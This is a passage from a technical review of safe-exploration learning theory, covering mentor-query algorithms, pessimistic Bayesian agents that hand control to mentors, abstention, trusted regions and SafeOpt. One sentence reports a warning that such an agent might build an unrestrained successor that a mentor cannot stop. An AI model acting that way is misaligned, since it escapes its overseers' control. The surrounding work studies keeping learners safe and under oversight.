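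The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. It must therefore rely entirely on the mentor's demonstrations. Since the payoffs cannot influence what the learner does, any guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

### Local generalization

To act without asking, the learner has to apply what the mentor did at one input to another. *Local generalization* is the assumption that this costs little if the inputs are similar:

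|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side compares two actions at the same input x: the mentor's choice at x and the mentor's choice at x′. If L = 0.5 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, copying the action from x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01. The bound has the same form as the Lipschitz error bar for nearby examples, but it limits the added risk from copying an action instead of the error of a prediction.

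Whether the assumption holds depends on the mentor as well as the world. Suppose a mentor drives towards a cliff and brakes ten metres before the edge. A learner that copies the mentor's action from slightly farther back will drive on for a moment past the braking point, which is still safe. If the mentor brakes only at the very edge, the same mistake is fatal, and the assumption holds only with an enormous L. More generally, wherever the mentor switches from one action to another, both actions must be almost equally safe.

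### Why rare questions are not enough in general

Local generalization alone does not make the problem solvable. By Theorem 4.1 of the 2024 paper, any learner whose number of queries grows more slowly than T has a worst-case expected regret that tends to 1 as T grows. This means that, in the worst case and for large T, the learner almost certainly fails to avoid a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This is true even if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

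To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is also safe at the ends of the section, but its payoff falls with slope L towards the middle. Because both actions are safe at the ends, the action that is safe throughout can be chosen independently for each section without breaking local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives no information about any other. In a section without a query, the learner can only guess, and on average it is wrong half the time.

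The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of rounds, T. With far more sections than queries, most sections never contain a query. But errors lower the payoff less when sections are narrow. With T sections, the lowest payoff is 1 − L/(2T), and even a learner that was wrong in every round would survive with a probability of at least about e^(−L/2), which is 0.61 for L = 1. With far fewer than T sections, each error lowers the payoff more, and the product of the payoffs goes to zero.

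For example, let L = 1, and suppose the learner asks for help 100 times in a million rounds. The proof uses 10,000 sections, the geometric mean of those two numbers, and at least 9,900 of them contain no query. The average loss per error is only 0.000025, but the learner makes nearly 500,000 errors, so its chance of getting through all the rounds is about 4 in a million.

This construction works because the mentor could be following any pattern of safe actions across the sections, and the number of sections grows without limit. The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy, the rule that assigns an action to every input, to come from a simpler class.

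### Asking when the nearest precedent is too far away

The algorithm has two parts. The first learns to predict the mentor's action with a version of *Hedge*, a standard method for online learning. Hedge keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies and picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight. In a certain share of rounds, chosen at random, the learner asks the mentor for help regardless of the input, then lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently from the mentor.

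The second part checks the action that the chosen policy proposes. It finds the nearest stored input at which the mentor took that same action. If the distance to it is above a threshold r, the learner asks the mentor and stores the current input with the mentor's action. Otherwise, the learner takes the proposed action.

Suppose the mentor chose action 0 at x = 0 and action 1 at x = 1, and the distance threshold is 0.5. At x = 5, the learner asks for help whichever action the policy proposes. At x = 0.9, it takes action 1 if the policy proposes it, since the precedent at x = 1 is only 0.1 away. But if the policy proposes action 0, the learner asks for help, because the nearest precedent for that action is 0.9 away. An ordinary distance rule, which ignores the mentor's action, would allow action 0 here because x = 0.9 is close to x = 1.

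The proof multiplies the number of errors by the cost of each. Hedge keeps the number of rounds in which the policy disagrees with the mentor small. When the learner acts without asking, the mentor took the same action at some input within r, so by local generalization the action costs at most L·r. The difference between two products of payoffs is never larger than the sum of the differences in each round, so the regret is at most

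L · r · (number of disagreements).

The queries come from the random checks and the distance check. Distance-check queries made when the policy was wrong cannot outnumber the disagreements. Among those made when the policy was right, any two inputs with the same action are more than r apart, so only a limited number for each action fit into a bounded space. That number grows like (1/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of input dimensions.

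### The rates in Theorem 5.2

The theorem covers two actions and a mentor whose policy belongs to a class that the learner knows. It allows either of two conditions. The class may have a finite VC dimension d, provided that the inputs are σ-*smooth*, meaning that no set of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as probable as under a uniform distribution. Alternatively, the class may have a finite *Littlestone dimension* d. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, and when it is finite the adversary may choose the inputs freely. With r = T^(−2/(2n+1)), the expected regret and number of queries are at most of the order of

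regret: (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ),

where D is the largest distance between any two observed inputs. (When the Littlestone dimension is the one used, σ drops out.) The table shows the powers of T for a million rounds, without constants or logarithms.

| Input dimensions | Distance threshold r | Regret scales as | Queries scale as |
|---|---|---|---|
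| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 930,000 |

The learner asks for help in about a quarter of the rounds with two dimensions and nearly three quarters with ten. With ten dimensions, a regret scale of 0.52 is also a very weak guarantee, since regret cannot exceed 1. Halving the regret takes 32 times as many rounds with two dimensions and about two million times as many with ten.

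The omitted factors can be large too. If the inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1 in ten dimensions, Dⁿ is 100,000, which puts the bound on queries so far above the number of rounds that it is uninformative. The random checks alone account for 250,000 of the queries in the table with two dimensions and 720,000 with ten, so unfamiliar inputs are not the main source of queries.

Regret against a perfect mentor can only accumulate from round to round, but the total is smaller for longer runs because the learner knows the run's length, T, in advance and sets a smaller threshold when T is larger.

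The paper gives a second algorithm, with explicit constants, for inputs on a line. It divides the line into short buckets and queries the mentor whenever an input falls into a bucket where it has not made a query before. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, L is 1 and the mentor switches action only once. Over a million rounds, one setting of the algorithm guarantees a regret of at most 0.004 with at most 158,000 queries, even if an adversary picks every input. The class of policies that switch action once has an infinite Littlestone dimension, so a learner that had to guess without a mentor could not learn it against such an adversary.

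### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee depends mostly on local generalization. Without it, a single error can be fatal, so the learner must make none. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible with few queries, even for smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension. The learner does not need to know the local generalization constant L, but a large L makes the guarantee weak.

The mentor must also be good. Regret measures how much worse the learner does than the mentor, so a learner that follows a reckless mentor into a catastrophe has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to deploy the system in applications where no mentor is almost always safe. The model also assumes that the mentor always replies before anything else happens.

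Finally, the learner has to know the class that contains the mentor's policy and be able to search it. Hedge needs a finite list of candidates that approximates the whole class. For a VC dimension of 2, two input dimensions and a million rounds, the paper's upper bound on the list's length is nearly 7 trillion candidates.

### Actions that cannot be undone

In the 2024 model, the mentor and the learner face the same inputs, so comparing them ignores that a better action could have led to a better situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) removed this limitation in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their model, each action influences which state comes next, some states are impossible to leave, and nobody resets the learner. The learner has to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe.

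The 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it is low forever. Without help, a learner cannot tell which action is which, and it cannot undo its choice. Some earlier definitions of regret compare the learner only with what was still possible in its current state, so a learner in Hell counts as a success. The 2025 paper instead compares the learner's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is T − 1.

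The proof converts one kind of learner into another in three steps:

1. Start with a learner that sees the correct action after every round, and let it see the action only in randomly chosen rounds.
2. Add the distance check, which turns this learner into one that avoids catastrophe.
3. Show that any learner that reliably avoids catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The third step works because the guarantee covers every permitted payoff function at once. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that describe the chances of moving into particular states. A learner with low regret for all of these payoffs must be nearly as likely as the mentor to be in any given set of good states. It therefore loses little reward in each round, and its total loss is at most about T times the regret for avoiding catastrophe.

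The method of asking a mentor for help in unfamiliar states requires local generalization for transitions between states. This means that copying the mentor's action from a similar state must change the probabilities of the next state by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states.

The learner treats a state as familiar if the nearest precedent for the proposed action is within T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions. For a million rounds, this threshold is 0.01 with two dimensions and 0.28 with ten. Both the lost reward and the number of queries grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. With two dimensions, the learner makes 100,000 queries and loses 100,000 out of a possible 1,000,000 in reward. With ten dimensions, both figures are about 530,000. The averages per round go to zero as T grows, but very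 slowly.

Plaut and colleagues state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They attribute the slow rates partly to the number of queries needed to cover a space with many dimensions, and partly to the learner starting with no data. A set of earlier demonstrations could reduce the number of queries considerably. They also want to study cautious learning without a mentor, since one may not always be available.

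Another limitation is that the guarantee depends on how distance is measured. In the paper's X-ray example, a spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone breaks local generalization. A better representation would place the two images far apart. The learner must be able to compute distances in this representation exactly, though it does not have to construct it. The paper compares this requirement to having a perfect OOD detector. Feature collapse therefore breaks the guarantee, because no value of L is large enough if two states with different safe actions have the same features.

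### Deferring to a mentor because the future looks bad

A Bayesian learner can decide when to ask for help without measuring distance from its training data. It keeps a probability for each possible model of the world and asks when disaster remains too likely under the models that still fit its experience. In 2020, Cohen and Hutter proposed an agent of this kind that acted on pessimistic models of the world and occasionally handed control to a mentor.

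*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler design. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −B, where B is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as nothing new happens. No past observation rules out the possibility that a new kind of event would start endless punishment, and the agent has little to gain by risking it.

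The agent follows the plan with the highest expected reward, unless that plan's predicted value is −1 or less, in which case a mentor acts instead. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to receiving −B forever and otherwise expects the top reward of 1. The plan's value is then 1 − (B + 1)q, so the mentor takes over once q reaches 2/(B + 1). This threshold is about 0.2% for B = 1,000 and about 2 in a million for B = 1,000,000.

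The measure of novelty here is the length of a computer program. An event is simple if a short program can detect it from the history. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if B is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length of that program in bits and C is a constant, the agent's own plan never triggers the event before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit of program length doubles the required B. The guarantee also covers desirable events, so the agent cannot be the first to achieve something good that is simple to describe.

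Mentors also take over at random times, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not try itself. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as or better than its best mentor in almost all steps, and that the share of steps taken by mentors goes to zero. But this can take a very long time. Under the theorem's schedule, a mentor's turn starts in step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the turns become longer over time. If the agent values a reward one step later at 99% of an immediate one, mentors still take about 70% of the steps around the millionth step, and about 4% around the trillionth.

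The Bayesian approach needs neither local generalization nor a measure of similarity, but its prior has to include the true environment. Ebtekar and Cohen's prior includes every environment that a computer program can approximate, which makes the agent impossible to compute exactly. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

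Any real version would have to approximate the ideal predictor, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines how this affects the guarantees. A predictor can be accurate on average over its training data and still be badly wrong about courses of action that were rare in training. An agent that searches for the most promising plan tends to choose plans about which the predictor is too optimistic. A stricter threshold for calling the mentor can compensate for a known error, but the limit on the error after a particular history grows in inverse proportion to the probability of that history in training. After a history with a probability of one in a million, the limit is a million times looser, so it is least useful after rare histories, when the agent most needs help.

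### Abstaining where two bounds disagree

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) studies a learner that has no mentor and may make errors. Each input is either drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution or inserted by an adversary, and the learner never finds out which. It incurs a penalty for every wrong answer and for abstaining on an input from the distribution, but not for abstaining on an inserted one. The setting is *agnostic*, meaning that the labels need not follow any rule, so the learner aims to make not many more errors than the best classifier in a given class.

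The algorithm uses *brackets*. A bracket consists of a lower and an upper classifier, which each output 0 or 1, and every classifier between them. The learner answers only if the lower and upper classifiers agree, and otherwise abstains. Suppose the class contains rules that switch from 0 to 1 at some point on a line, and a bracket covers all switching points between 0.40 and 0.41. The lower and upper classifiers disagree only between these points, so the learner abstains at 0.405. At 5 it answers 1, even if it has never seen an input above 1.

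The learner builds many brackets from the inputs seen so far, without using their labels, so that the two bounds in each bracket rarely disagree on ordinary inputs. In each round, it picks a bracket at random according to weights, as in Hedge. After seeing the label, it lowers the weight of every bracket that answered wrongly. Brackets that abstained keep their weight relative to each other, so the brackets that keep the most weight tend to be those that abstain on troublesome inputs.

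With a suitable setting, the extra errors and the penalized abstentions over T rounds both grow as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the class. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, both can grow as √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. The exponents don't depend on the number of input dimensions, but the other factors do. For classifiers with a flat boundary, those factors grow only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

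The drawback is that the learner is certain to make errors in some cases. Earlier work showed that for some classes, even with a VC dimension of 1, every learner that doesn't know the distribution makes at least about √T errors or √T penalized abstentions. Montasser also covers a version in which the learner sees the label only when it answers. By contrast, a learner with a mentor finds out the right action only when it asks.

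## Holding back when there is nobody to ask

A company with many deployed systems may be unable to give each one a mentor, and even a good mentor may reply too late. A learner without a mentor can still choose to do nothing when an input is unfamiliar. But it then doesn't see what would have happened if it had acted, so a learner that always holds back never finds out where it could have acted safely.

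### A choice between acting and doing nothing

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. In each of T rounds, it receives an input x and either follows the policy or does nothing. Doing nothing gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives a reward r(x) of at most 1, with no lower limit, because a single action can do enormous harm but rarely brings an enormous benefit. The learner observes r(x), with some noise, only when it follows the policy.

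In the model, an input x is less familiar the greater its distance ‖x‖ from the origin, where following the policy has a positive reward. The reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. For example, if L = 1 and the reward at the origin is 0.5, the policy is certainly worth following within a distance of 0.5. At a distance of 100, the reward could be as low as −99.5.

Regret is the difference between the better of the two rewards and the reward the learner got, summed over all rounds. The learner does well if its average regret per round goes to zero as T grows. Regret adds up losses, whereas the guarantees for learners with a mentor use the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe.

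### Two impossibility results

Many standard learning algorithms begin by trying every action once. Theorem 4.1 shows that this can be disastrous. Suppose the inputs follow a distribution whose average distance from the origin is infinite, such as the Cauchy distribution, which has a bell shape but produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does. Let the reward for acting be r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖. A learner that acts on its first input x₁, whatever it is, could have had 0 by doing nothing, so its expected regret is at least

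E[0 − (1 − L‖x₁‖)] = L·E‖x₁‖ − 1 = ∞.

Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first action does not help, and neither does acting with some constant probability. The learner has to take into account how far the input is from its training data.

Theorem 4.2 shows that caution is sometimes not enough either. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, and a fair coin flip picks one of two reward functions. Under the first, the policy works everywhere and the reward is always 1. Under the second, the reward is 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT for every input. The learner cannot tell which reward function it faces until it acts.

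If the learner ever acts, it loses LT − 1 in the bad world. If it never acts, it loses 1 in every round of the good world, or T in total. Each world has probability one half, so the expected regret is at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, this lower bound is 499.5. The average regret per round therefore never goes to zero, whatever the learner does.

This proof places the inputs farther out for longer runs. If they stayed at a fixed distance, a long enough run would make up for the loss from a trial, since a loss of 1,000 is ruinous over 1,000 rounds but minor over a million. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every run length. A fatal crash is irreparable however long the run, so the model captures only part of what makes such errors serious.

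### The trusted region

The algorithm never acts outside a *trusted region*, a ball around the origin with radius ln T. It divides this region into cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of input dimensions, and records the average reward of its actions in each cube. Inside the region it acts unless

average reward + margin for noise + L√n·w < 0.

The last term on the left allows for differences in reward within a cube. The learner therefore stops acting in a cube only when even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is negative, and it acts in any cube it has not tried yet.

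For a million rounds in one dimension, the radius is 13.8 and there are about 2,800 cubes, which are short intervals in this case. With L = 1, no single action in the region can lose much more than 13.8. The learner needs more trials to prove that a cube is bad if the harm is slight. With a noise variance of 1, it needs up to about 460 trials for a cube with an average reward of −1, for a total loss of around 460. A cube with an average reward of −10 takes only about 5 trials, for a total loss of around 50.

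Theorem 5.2 bounds the expected regret, up to a constant factor, by

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ² describes the size of the noise. The first term covers mistakes inside the trusted region and the second covers missed opportunities outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both grow more slowly than T.

The first term grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. A learner that never acts has a regret of at most T, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T. The last column of the table below shows how long the run must be for the first term to fall below T, with L + σ² and the constant factor both set to 1.

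| Input dimensions | T^((n+1)/(n+2)) for a million rounds | Rounds before the first term falls below T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 24 million |
| 2 | 32,000 | about 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 320,000 | about 10³⁹⁰ |

The second term depends on how often extreme inputs occur. For normally distributed inputs, it shrinks to zero as T grows. For a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1, about 4.6% of inputs lie outside a radius of 13.8, so the learner does nothing in about 46,000 out of a million rounds.

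Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one input dimension and up to 500,000 rounds. The inputs came from either a normal distribution with a variance of 5 or a Cauchy distribution. The reward for acting was either a constant 1 or 1 − |x|, which is positive only within 1 unit of the origin. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. A standard algorithm that explores without regard to distance did well in three but failed badly when Cauchy inputs were combined with the reward 1 − |x|.

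The most extreme of 500,000 Cauchy inputs typically lies more than 400,000 units out, so the learner can lose almost as much on one trial there as it could gain over the whole run. The most extreme normal input is only about 11 units out, which is inside the trusted region's radius of 13.1, so the distance rule made almost no difference for normal inputs.

The algorithm must know L and the noise level, and the proof assumes that inputs arrive independently from one distribution. The algorithm also doesn't use a good result in one cube as evidence about neighbouring cubes. Liaw and Plaut suggest that such a result could justify enlarging the trusted region. An older method from robotics and medicine enlarges its trusted region in this way.

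### Acting only where the data show it is safe

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced *SafeOpt*, in which a learner looks for the best setting of a system, such as the electrodes that stimulate an injured spinal cord, where a bad setting causes pain or damage. Each setting x has an unknown value f(x), and the learner must never try a setting whose value is below a safety limit h. It chooses which settings to try, whereas Liaw and Plaut's learner has to respond to whatever input arrives.

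SafeOpt starts from at least one setting already known to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and computes a lower confidence bound, the posterior mean minus β standard deviations. In the original version, a new setting x′ counts as safe if some safe setting x satisfies

lower bound at x − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

A common variant drops the Lipschitz constant and requires only that the lower bound at x′ itself be at least h. Among the safe settings, the learner considers those that might be the best and those whose results might show that more settings are safe. It then tries whichever of these has the widest confidence interval.

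SafeOpt's test is therefore the opposite of Liaw and Plaut's. If the estimated reward is −1, give or take 3, and the limit is 0, Liaw and Plaut's learner acts because the reward could be as high as 2, while SafeOpt holds back because it could be as low as −4. Liaw and Plaut can use their test because no loss inside the trusted region is very large.

SafeOpt can miss the best setting because it may never cross a range of unsafe settings between its starting point and a better safe region. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt only with the best setting that is reachable through safe ones.

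Another test of SafeOpt used film ratings, where a film was "unsafe" if the user rated it below the average of all ratings. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations, which included *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, were all safe. An algorithm without the safety rule recommended an unsafe film, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, as its fourth. On recorded responses to spinal stimulation in rats, SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable settings, while the algorithm without the rule soon chose an unsafe one.

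### Two steps on a line

Suppose a setting x can be any number from 0 upwards, the safety limit is 0, and the results are noise-free. The Gaussian process has an RBF kernel with ℓ = 1 and a prior mean of 0, and β = 2. Before any trials, the lower bound is −2 everywhere, so the learner can try only the starting point x = 0, which an engineer knows to be safe.

**Step 1.** The learner tries x = 0 and gets a value of 1. With k = exp(−x²/2), the posterior mean is now k and the standard deviation is √(1 − k²). A setting is safe if

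k − 2√(1 − k²) ≥ 0,

which holds up to x = 0.47.

**Step 2.** The learner tries x = 0.47, the most uncertain setting allowed, and gets 1 again. At x = 1 the mean is now 0.78 and the standard deviation 0.31, so the lower bound is 0.16 and the setting is safe. The allowed region extends to x = 1.07.

If the second result had been 0.5, the region would have grown only to 0.71, because the values would seem to be falling. The boundary depends on the results as well as on distance, so the learner expands the region quickly where results are good and more slowly as they approach the limit.

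*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of growth in simulated control tasks. Over twelve iterations, the average standard deviation fell from 0.177 to 0.052 and the region certified as safe grew by about 27.7%, with no violations.

### When the kernel or its settings are wrong

In the example, β = 2 is correct only for some functions. Each kernel comes with a *norm*, a number that measures how large and how wiggly a function is by that kernel's standards. (The full name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, or RKHS norm.) A weighted sum of kernels, a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₘk(x, xₘ), has a squared norm equal to the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. If results contain no noise and the norm of f is at most B, then

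|f(x) − mean(x)| ≤ B · standard deviation(x)

at every x. So β = 2 is safe in the example if the norm is at most 2. The first step depends strongly on both assumptions:

| Length scale ℓ | Assumed norm B | Region allowed after step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 to 0.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.83 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 to 0.10 |

If the true function falls below 0 at x = 0.7, a learner that assumes either ℓ = 2 or B = 1 may try an unsafe setting on its second trial. A learner that assumes B = 10 is safe, but it advances so slowly that it may never reach a useful setting.

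With noise, the original theorem sets β to the square root of 2B + 300γ·log³(t/δ), where B bounds the squared norm, γ measures how much t trials can reveal about the function, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Even with γ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the interval at the tenth trial must extend more than 300 standard deviations on each side. Engineers usually set β to 2 or 3 instead, so the guarantee no longer applies.

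In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues measured the consequences by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function with a norm of 10. They gave it the correct kernel and length scale and started each run from a random safe point.

| How the researchers set β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 of 10,000 |
| A newer valid formula with the true norm, 10 | 0 of 10,000 |
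| The same formula with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 of 10,000 |

The newer formula gives intervals narrow enough to use, but it still needs a bound on the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive one from what engineers normally know about a system. Data from safe trials give only a lower limit on the norm. A wrong length scale can make the problem worse, because a function with a finite norm under one RBF kernel may not have one under another with a longer ℓ, and then no value of B is large enough. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that nobody can at present ensure the safety of SafeOpt in practice while it relies on such a bound.

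The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which wrong Gaussian process settings also led to safety violations on real equipment. Many later users have therefore fixed the settings in advance, most often with a short length scale and a rougher kernel than the RBF, though the review notes that it is not always clear how to choose these settings for an unknown function. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes mobile-network antennas, raising the length scale to 4 widened the region the algorithm classified as safe and increased the risk of unsafe choices.

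*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the norm from data. It generates many random functions that fit the results so far and takes a value near the top of their norms as the estimate. In a test on 200 artificial functions, this underestimated the norm only twice. The method also tuned the controller of a real inverted pendulum over 30 trials, none of them unsafe. But the guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which nobody can check.

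Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm from how fast the fitted function converges as data accumulate. Their method has a firmer theoretical basis, but it needs noise-free results from places already safe to sample, and it does not cover the RBF kernel.

The other approach is to drop the norm from the safety test. *Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization* (LoSBO), which Fiedler and colleagues proposed in 2024, allows x′ after a trial at x with result y if

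y − E − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible noise. This is the Lipschitz error bar from the section on nearby examples, with an allowance for noise. The Gaussian process now only suggests which safe setting to try next, so a wrong length scale can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

With y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0, a learner may move up to 0.45 from the trial. If L and E are correct, the guarantee is certain rather than probable. An engineer can sometimes get L from physics or a detailed simulation. Estimating L from trials on the real system is circular, because those trials must already be safe.

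### When doing nothing is harmful

Liaw and Plaut assume that their learner can always get 0 by doing nothing, and SafeOpt assumes that a known safe setting is always available. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge of the system (*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

In a moving car, "doing nothing" could mean keeping the same steering and speed, which soon causes a crash. Stopping can also be dangerous in a fast lane or on a railway crossing. Suppose the default action has a reward of g(x) instead of 0. If g is known, changes gradually and is never very low, the learner can apply Liaw and Plaut's method to the difference r(x) − g(x). But if both the policy and the default might be catastrophic on an unfamiliar input, the learner faces the Heaven or Hell problem again and can only guess.

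Someone therefore has to design the default and test it in the situations where the learner will need it. Switching off the motors would be a poor default for a drone. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) starts instead from controller settings that already fly the drone safely. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) starts from the standard-of-care decision, which is what a doctor would ordinarily do and whose risks are familiar.

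A car also needs enough time and distance to carry out its default. At 30 metres per second, a car braking gently at 3 metres per second squared takes 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop. If it first recognizes an unfamiliar obstacle at 100 metres, gentle braking is not a safe default, and it needs another, such as braking harder or changing lanes. The car also needs a suitable place to stop, which the Waymo taxis stuck on flooded streets did not have.

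Liaw and Plaut's model leaves this out because its inputs arrive independently, so doing nothing in one round has no effect on the next. In a car, each action changes which defaults remain available a few seconds later. The decision to abstain must therefore depend on both how unfamiliar the current input is and whether the car can still complete the default safely.
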